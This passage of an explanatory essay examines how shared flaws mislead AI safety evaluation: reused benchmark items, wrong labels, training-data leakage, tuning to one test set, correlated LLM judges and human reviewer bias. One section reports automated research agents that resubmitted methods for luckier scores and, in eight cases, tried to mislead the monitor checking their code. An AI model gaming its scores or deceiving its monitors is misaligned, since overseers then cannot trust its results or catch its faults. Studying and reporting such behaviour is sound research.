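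Human researchers have shared serious errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to show that a whole field of experts can be wrong and that repeated testing often corrects the error. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

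Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks the safe feedback this process needs, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. This is too strong for present research, since researchers can test their methods on models too weak to do great harm. They also note that such models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. The premise is more convincing for a future system that behaves well in every test and whose first serious failure is irreversible. Experience with weaker models will help if similar failures appear in them first, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

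Researchers could test some of the forecasts now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the answers are known but the agents have not seen them. They also suggest measuring how well agents predict correlated events.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some alignment research already has a way to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic report from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply to Bowkis and colleagues that in their own work "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), refers more cautiously to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

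Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored that model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results but never saw the test questions.

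The researchers scored the method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Raising a result from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a second benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing reduced almost all the failures in conversations staged by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

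The agents also outperformed experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

These results show that when a failure has a good benchmark, agents can make progress on it without a person judging each fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the results may not extend to open-ended research, which is the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues.

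### Errors that a benchmark leaves in place

People still have to judge the benchmark. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. If 5% of its labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 examples would have a 28% chance of including no wrong labels. The benchmark might also measure the wrong thing, and agents that optimise a score can raise it without improving the property it is meant to measure.

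Claude models did much of the checking. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the Petri audits. The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that Claude failed to recognise. Some benchmarks used fixed scoring rules instead of an LLM judge, so they did not depend on Claude in the same way.

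The agents' methods were also very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers attribute this to the dominant literature, and the agents also shared a literature survey and each other's results. A mistake in that literature could therefore carry over to most of the methods. People might not have been more original, since an LLM judge scored the winning sycophancy method 39 for novelty and the human ideas 36.

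Benchmarks can't detect failures that nobody has thought to measure. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers caution that the result covers only those ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

A benchmark also doesn't settle how to combine results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. One of their three ability tests, IFEval, used 200 prompts to measure how exactly a model follows instructions. With so few prompts, a method failed only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods all passed, but the IFEval score fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

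Each pass was correct under the rule, because any one of these falls could be due to chance. But if the methods had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The runs were not fully independent, since they used the same prompts and only five starting models, so chance is more plausible than that figure suggests. Even so, a reader who counted the ten passes as separate signs that the methods preserve ability could miss a loss that becomes clear only when the scores are compared.

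## How do shared test data and labels mislead several evaluations at once?

Similar results on several benchmarks can come from shared flaws, though evaluators often treat them as confirmation. Benchmarks with different names may contain the same test items or the same wrong labels. Their items may also have leaked into the model's training data, or researchers may have tuned many models against one public test set.

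### Reused test items

Many safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. AdvBench, an influential early collection of 520 requests, appeared in 2023, and later developers reused some of them. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 of their 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from two other collections. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced 313 requests, about 10% of them from AdvBench and 20% from other earlier sources. The base set of *SALAD-Bench* (2024) has 21,318 questions, of which 359 came from AdvBench, about 5,500 came from other open datasets, and the rest were written by a language model.

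This shared origin is easy to overlook. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench because the two benchmarks "stress different forms of harmful behavior", although nearly a fifth of JailbreakBench comes from AdvBench.

Exact repeats seem to be rare. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 requests from five benchmarks, including AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and removed 27 duplicates (1.4%). But StrongREJECT alone took about 31 requests from AdvBench, so the count probably misses some that developers had reworded, which a search for identical text won't find. A lightly reworded request tests almost the same thing as the original.

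Benchmarks with no requests in common can still share a definition of harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, by Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), examines five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. Any harm those policies omit is likely to be missing from all five. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), ten of 22 people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses said they reused existing datasets. People who build on such datasets often inherit their definitions of harm.

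### What the shared sources leave out

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted requests from ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories and found far too many about fraud, hacking, sexual content and stereotypes, and too few about self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy. A model that handled self-harm badly could have done well on most of those datasets. Newer collections have filled some of these gaps, but unevenly. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them, of which one concentrates on self-harm and another on privacy.

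Most safety datasets are in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found a clear lack of other languages and of natural conversations. Combining datasets doesn't necessarily help. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled about 43,000 prompts from seven public sources and discarded any that were not in English. A good result on all seven sources would not show how a model responds to the same requests in Bengali.

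*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks (81%) tested only known risks that the developers had defined in advance. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Adding more benchmarks of the usual kind would make the results for known risks more precise but leave other risks untested.

### Wrong labels

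One wrong label in a benchmark's answer key can make several capable models appear to fail together. For example, the research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group discovered in January 2026 that a fault in its grading had affected one problem. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three settings had all solved it but received no credit. This single fault caused all five apparent failures, which had looked like strong evidence that the problem was beyond these models.

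The benchmark had many other errors. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final count after human review, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, needed revision for similar reasons. Outside reviewers reported ambiguous questions, wrong answers, and explanations that contradicted the answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) had experts check every question with help from AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The corrected and unsettled questions, 73% of the total, did not necessarily have wrong answers, because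 some corrections concerned a question's wording and the unsettled questions may be sound. But the errors did affect results. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

Older benchmarks have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen popular ones. In most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad labels or questions. They inspected only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that every model agreed with. Such audits are least likely to find errors that models share with the people who wrote the labels.

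Wrong labels spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question. They looked for wrong labels by comparing 114 models' answers. On a sound question, stronger models choose the labelled answer more often than weaker ones, so if they choose it less often, the label is probably wrong. About 81% of the 874 items flagged this way had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 made the final judgement on each label using several strong models' assessments. If strong models share a mistake, the method could therefore flag a correct label as wrong, and the final judgement could repeat the error.

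Labels that record which of two replies is better are harder to audit. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined 450 suspicious pairs from the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels to be wrong, but models from three companies agreed that the label was wrong for only 38 pairs.

Correcting labels can change a score a great deal. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify the meaning of a word in a sentence. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original labels and 95.6% against corrected ones. The corrections removed about 70% of the model's apparent errors.

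Label errors can also affect many individual results while barely changing the overall score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the image labels raised one model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. But 26% of its original errors became correct answers and 13% of its original successes became errors, so about 18% of the images were graded differently. A developer who used the original results to decide which failures to fix would have worked on many answers that were already correct and missed many real errors.

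### Test items in the training data

If a model has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, its score may reflect memory more than ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this in four base models, which are models that have not yet had training to follow instructions. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model several solved examples from a benchmark, followed by one test question.
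2. Let it keep writing after it has answered, up to a fixed length.
3. Compare the extra text with the benchmark's other test items, leaving out any that were in the input.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer appear together, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing.

Earlier tests often gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, which the model might guess. In this test, the input contains no part of the item the model reproduces, so a full match is much stronger evidence of memorization. After answering one programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order, including the misspelling "examble".

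ERNIE reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the math problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 0% and 0.8%, respectively. A developer might have taken high scores from ERNIE on these three tests as separate signs of broad ability.

The researchers then gave each model no credit for the items it had leaked. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This correction is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items without seeing them. It cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely below the model's real ability. The new ranking shows how much ERNIE's lead depended on leaked items, but doesn't establish that ERNIE is the weakest model.

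The test can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet only 6% of it counted as leaked from ERNIE, probably because its reference solutions differ. A developer who saw only that figure might use HumanEval+ as an independent check on a model that had memorised nearly all of the original problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that searching for matching text also fails when a question is new but the model has already learned the answer as a fact.

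Leakage affects safety tests too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, also appeared in the safety training data, compared with 2 of 520 from AdvBench. The researchers removed the overlapping prompts, but an evaluator who had not checked could have mistaken memorised refusals for general caution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a model that screens for harmful requests. It was right on 91.0% of published prompts and 33.8% of new ones, though the new prompts also differed in style.

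Wrong labels can help reveal leakage, because a capable model that has not seen them should often disagree with them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have been trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Its answers alone can't distinguish these explanations.

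### Repeated tuning against one test set

A test set can become misleading even if nobody sees its questions. Suppose researchers try 1,000 versions of a filter on the same 100 attacks, and each version blocks half of all attacks on average. If their scores vary independently, the top-scoring version will block about 66 of the 100 test attacks but still only half of new ones. Any other benchmark that reuses some of those 100 attacks will appear to confirm part of the improvement.

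The same effect inflates scores near the top of public leaderboards and lowers those near the bottom, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains. Researchers can make it worse by using each score to decide what to try next. The organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, acknowledged this risk. By 2024, they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

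How large a test set must be to stay reliable under repeated submissions depends on what the leaderboard reveals. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), if the leaderboard reports only new best results on a few criteria, the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With many criteria, it can grow with the square root. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require a test set ten times as large, compared with twice as large under logarithmic growth. Detailed results help developers find weaknesses, but they also make the test set unreliable after fewer submissions.

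### Five benchmarks and one flawed pool

Suppose five safety benchmarks each contain 100 harmful requests, of which 60 appear in all five and 40 are unique to that benchmark. Model A's training data included the 60 shared requests, and it refuses all of them but only 70% of the unique ones. Model B's training data included none of the requests, and it refuses 80% of both the shared and the unique requests.

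| Requests counted | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one benchmark (100) | 88% | 80% |
| All five, counting each request once (260) | 77% | 80% |
| Only those outside the pool (200) | 70% | 80% |

All five benchmarks rank A as safer only because they share a pool of requests that A had already seen. B is safer on every other request. The pool gives A an advantage of 12 refusals, which becomes 60 when the five scores are added together, while the other requests give B an advantage of 20, so A leads by 40 in total. If the evaluator counts the pool only once, B leads by eight.

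Reusing requests would make the five benchmarks less informative even without leakage. If chance affects each request independently and equally, two benchmarks that share a pool of 60 of their 100 requests have a correlation of 0.6 between the errors in their scores. By Kish's formula, the average of the five scores is then only as precise as the average of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or 1.47, independent benchmarks. Counting each of the 260 distinct requests once would raise this to 2.6. Neither average removes the error from leakage, which the evaluator can avoid only by dropping or replacing the pool.

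The overlap in this example is much larger than the 1.4% of exact repeats among the five real safety benchmarks. It is closer to the overlap that results when developers build several benchmarks from one source and reword the items.

### Rankings on fresh or corrected tests

Despite these problems, model rankings often stay roughly the same when evaluators change the test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording questions lowered scores but largely preserved rankings. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections and rankings stayed broadly similar. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after label correction had a Kendall's τ of 0.90, which means about 95% of model pairs kept their order.

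This is good evidence that shared errors often affect models in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the tests measure what their developers intended. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models on exams written in several languages and on translations of an English test. For three of the exams, the model rankings agreed closely with those from the translated test (τ between 0.87 and 0.89). But strong models tend to do well on many tests, so high agreement may mostly reflect general ability. For one Swedish test τ was only 0.51, possibly because the test depends on knowledge specific to Sweden. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests should help to predict.

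For safety, an agent's score usually matters more than its rank. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, but if a developer had required a 70% success rate, both agents would have passed on the original tasks and failed on the modified ones. Some of the drop may have occurred because the modified tasks were harder.

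A new set of test requests can reveal that models memorised answers to the old set, but it will have the same gaps in coverage if its developers use the same harm categories and language. The models' ranking may then stay the same because both tests omit the harms on which the models differ.

Safety rankings are also less stable than the general results suggest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks gave agents contradictory rankings. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 models with every combination of request set and scoring method from their five benchmarks, though they left one scoring method out of the rankings because it marked almost every answer unsafe. Some models stayed near the top or bottom throughout, including two whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. Models in the middle, which a developer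 would most need to compare carefully, moved much more, and one trained for finance ranged over nine places. The benchmarks generally agreed about fraud and adult content, but not about privacy, political campaigning or hate.

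## How many independent opinions does a panel of reviewers give?

Developers often put the same question to several reviewers or LLM judges and accept the majority's answer. The classic mathematical case for this is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, published in 1785.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, k, choose between two answers. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are conditionally independent. The chance that the majority is right is then

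Σ C(k, i) pⁱ(1−p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i voters are right. Condorcet's result is that this chance rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a panel of three is right 65% of the time, a panel of nine 73%, and a panel of 101 about 98%. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, as happens when programs vote on very hard inputs.

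The theorem fails if some cases are much harder than others, even when the judges never communicate. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on 70% of cases and 20% of the time on the rest, or 69% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of nine judges would be right 89% of the time. Instead it would be right about 70.5% of the time, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the hard cases. As the panel grew, its accuracy would approach 70%, the share of cases that most judges get right.

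### Nine language models as judges

Kohli tested how far a panel of language models falls short of what the theorem predicts. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs, drawn equally from those with low, medium and high human disagreement.

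Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Their nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns but independent votes, and that panel was right about 94% of the time. A simpler calculation also gives about 94%, assuming nine independent judges of average accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the two wrong answers. With three possible answers, wrong votes can split, so the right answer can win with only four votes.

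Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, but on 29 of them (9.1%) they all chose the same wrong answer. That error rate is hundreds of times the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

The pattern was similar on two other sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies.

| Test | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
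|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers. But some judges made the panel worse. In the main test, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it most, by 1.3 percentage points.

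Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average φ was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Contested answers and the human comparison

Many of these questions have no clearly right answer. If one sentence is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the other is "A man is outdoors", some people will say the second follows and others that it is only likely. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample where people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, the most common human answer got less than half of the votes. In such cases the models may have given a reasonable minority answer.

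Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli simulated independent judges whose accuracy varied with how much people disagreed about a pair. That variation accounted for 7% of the panel's shortfall with three levels of disagreement, and 13.5% with ten. However, human disagreement measures how hard a question is for people. Some questions that people find easy may be hard for most language models, and in the Eckhardt–Lee model that alone would make the judges' errors correlate.

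People's errors appeared less correlated. Kohli drew ten human answers at random for each pair of sentences and found they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That corresponds to an average φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 by Kish's formula.

This comparison favours people, because the answer key is those same people's majority opinion. If most of them make the same mistake, it counts as the correct answer and any model that avoids it is marked wrong. Kohli also sampled from pooled answers, which don't record who gave each one. The estimate therefore describes a random group of annotators, and answers from a panel of colleagues with the same training might be more correlated.

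### Can a better way of counting votes help?

Kohli tried three methods of recovering some of the lost accuracy by giving more weight to better or more distinctive judges. The first, *Dawid–Skene*, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. It assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct answer, so it can overestimate the reliability of judges who repeat the same error. It scored 70.7% on the main test, lower than a simple majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

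Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. The judges were almost equally accurate, so their weights were almost equal. The third method gave less weight to judges whose errors coincided with those of other judges. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the data.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can extract a third independent opinion from 2.2 effective votes is too strong as a general claim. Kish's formula describes an average in which every vote counts equally. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 pairs, though it is difficult to know which judge to believe.

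Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success with a method that models the dependence directly. Physicists devised the Ising model to describe magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Applied to yes-or-no votes, it gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote yes together. Both can differ according to the true answer. The log-odds that the true answer is yes are then

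b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. An ordinary weighted vote has only the first two terms. The third adjusts the result for each pair that votes yes together. If judges depend on each other in the same way whatever the true answer is, the pair terms cancel out and a weighted vote is best, provided its weights and threshold allow for the dependence.

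When the dependence between judges varies with the true answer, their pattern of agreement is evidence. For example, nine judges might each flag half of all safe systems and half of all unsafe ones, so that any single vote is worthless. If they vote independently on safe systems but always vote the same way on unsafe ones, they will agree on only one in 256 safe systems, on average. A unanimous vote is therefore strong evidence that the system is unsafe, even if all nine judges passed it. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a less extreme version, in which every judge is better than chance. A method that assumes conditional independence still gets a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges it uses, while the best method's error rate falls to zero as judges are added.

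They then tested ten LLM judges on three practical tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same dependence for both answers | Ising model, dependence varies with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
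| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These are large gains, and the method learned from the votes alone, without being given the correct answers. They don't directly contradict Kohli's results, because the judges and tasks were different and Kohli did not try an Ising model. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which beat the panel on three of Kohli's four tests.

Learning without right answers is also risky for safety work, because the method cannot tell a mistake shared by nearly all the judges from the truth. It looks for the two groups of cases that best explain the votes, whether or not those votes are correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small labelled sample.

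### A shared tendency to approve

Judges can be biased in the same direction, and a majority vote does little to correct this. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

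In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A veto rule that rejected any feedback at least four judges called invalid caught 30.9%, and it still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback.

They obtained better estimates of each model's overall quality by measuring the judges' bias and correcting for it. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge approves a share v of valid feedback and w of invalid feedback, the judge will approve

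gv + (1−g)w

of the total. Suppose a judge approves 97% of valid feedback and 80% of invalid feedback. If it approves 95.3% of a model's feedback, solving for g shows that 90% is valid. The largest error of this method was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto rule. It assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every model it grades, and it can't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong.

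The methods differ in how much labelled data they need:

| Method | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | None |
| Dawid–Skene | None |
| Weights based on accuracy or error correlation | A sample with right answers, to measure each judge's errors |
| Ising model | None to fit it (the tests used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled cases), but a small sample to check the result |
| Four-vote veto | A sample with right answers, to choose the number of votes |
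| Correction for judges' bias | Human labels for the feedback of five models |

### Judges that prefer their own work

An LLM judge shows *self-preference* if it rates its own output above equally good or better work from another source. Detecting this requires a separate measure of quality, because the model's own work may be better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that favoured its own output on such tasks could therefore reject better human work. It might do so because it recognises its own style, or because it applies the same mistaken standard when writing and when judging.

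Adding judges from other companies removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but not the related bias that Goel and colleagues found, in which judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. The bias can also enter through the answer key. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because agreement between GPT-4o and Claude had determined some of its answers, and models from both families were on the panel.

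### Random disagreement and shared bias among people

Human reviewers often disagree, but a bias they all share is more dangerous than their disagreements. As with correlated votes, adding reviewers averages out their individual errors but not the shared bias. Comparing their scores doesn't reveal the bias, because it doesn't make them disagree.

Peer review has a large random component. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. More reviewers would have made these decisions more consistent. But the experiment couldn't reveal a shared bias, such as a preference for fashionable methods, because both committees would have made the same mistake.

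Reviewers who see the same information before giving their judgments can all err in the same direction. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. This effect is called *anchoring*. If several safety reviewers see one reviewer's score before giving their own, their scores may all move towards it and share its error.

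A suggestion from an AI system can have an even stronger effect. In a 2023 study of mammogram reading, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, those figures were 82% and 46%.

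If an AI system is wrong on 10% of cases, a reader like the least experienced radiologists would also be wrong on 80% of those, or 8% of all cases. A reader who was wrong 20% of the time whatever the AI suggested would share its error on 2% of all cases. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may therefore catch few of its mistakes, even if they are good at the task when working alone.

### Can people and models judge safety research?

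In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured human and model judgement of AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

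The researchers' first opinions agreed little better than chance. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, the researchers in the other discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only when the first researcher reported strong confidence in their revised opinion. The two pairs had not spoken to each other, so persuasion within a pair can't explain the rise. But the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

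Baig and colleagues also used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such errors. Other disagreements were more substantial. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

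For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. Both figures measure agreement on unusually clear cases and don't establish that the preferred proposals would lead to better research. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share some of their mistakes.

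The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so most of these scores are consistent with guessing. The top score, by Claude Fable 5, is only weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was not guessing.

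Some of the errors were systematic. The human researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often judged by that standard anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it chose the researchers' preferred proposal in only about a quarter of the same-question pairs.

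A judge that scores near 50% adds almost nothing to a panel. If a judge scores reliably below 50%, it is following some rule that conflicts with the researchers' preferences, and adding more judges that follow the same rule would make the majority worse. Even if their errors were independent, nine judges that were each right 41% of the time would produce a correct majority only 29% of the time.

With so few pairs, even the lowest score, about 41%, could be bad luck. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

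Readers of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web, and the models had no discussion stage.

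## What happens when many tests measure the same stand-in for safety?

Tests with different questions and graders can still fail together if they all measure the same proxy. Suppose a developer has three tests of honesty. One uses multiple-choice questions, one has an LLM judge grade conversations, and one has people read transcripts. A biased LLM judge would distort only one result. But all three tests count the model's false statements in staged situations and assume that a model that rarely lies there will rarely lie in real use. If that assumption is wrong, all three results are misleading.

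### Why alignment research relies on proxies

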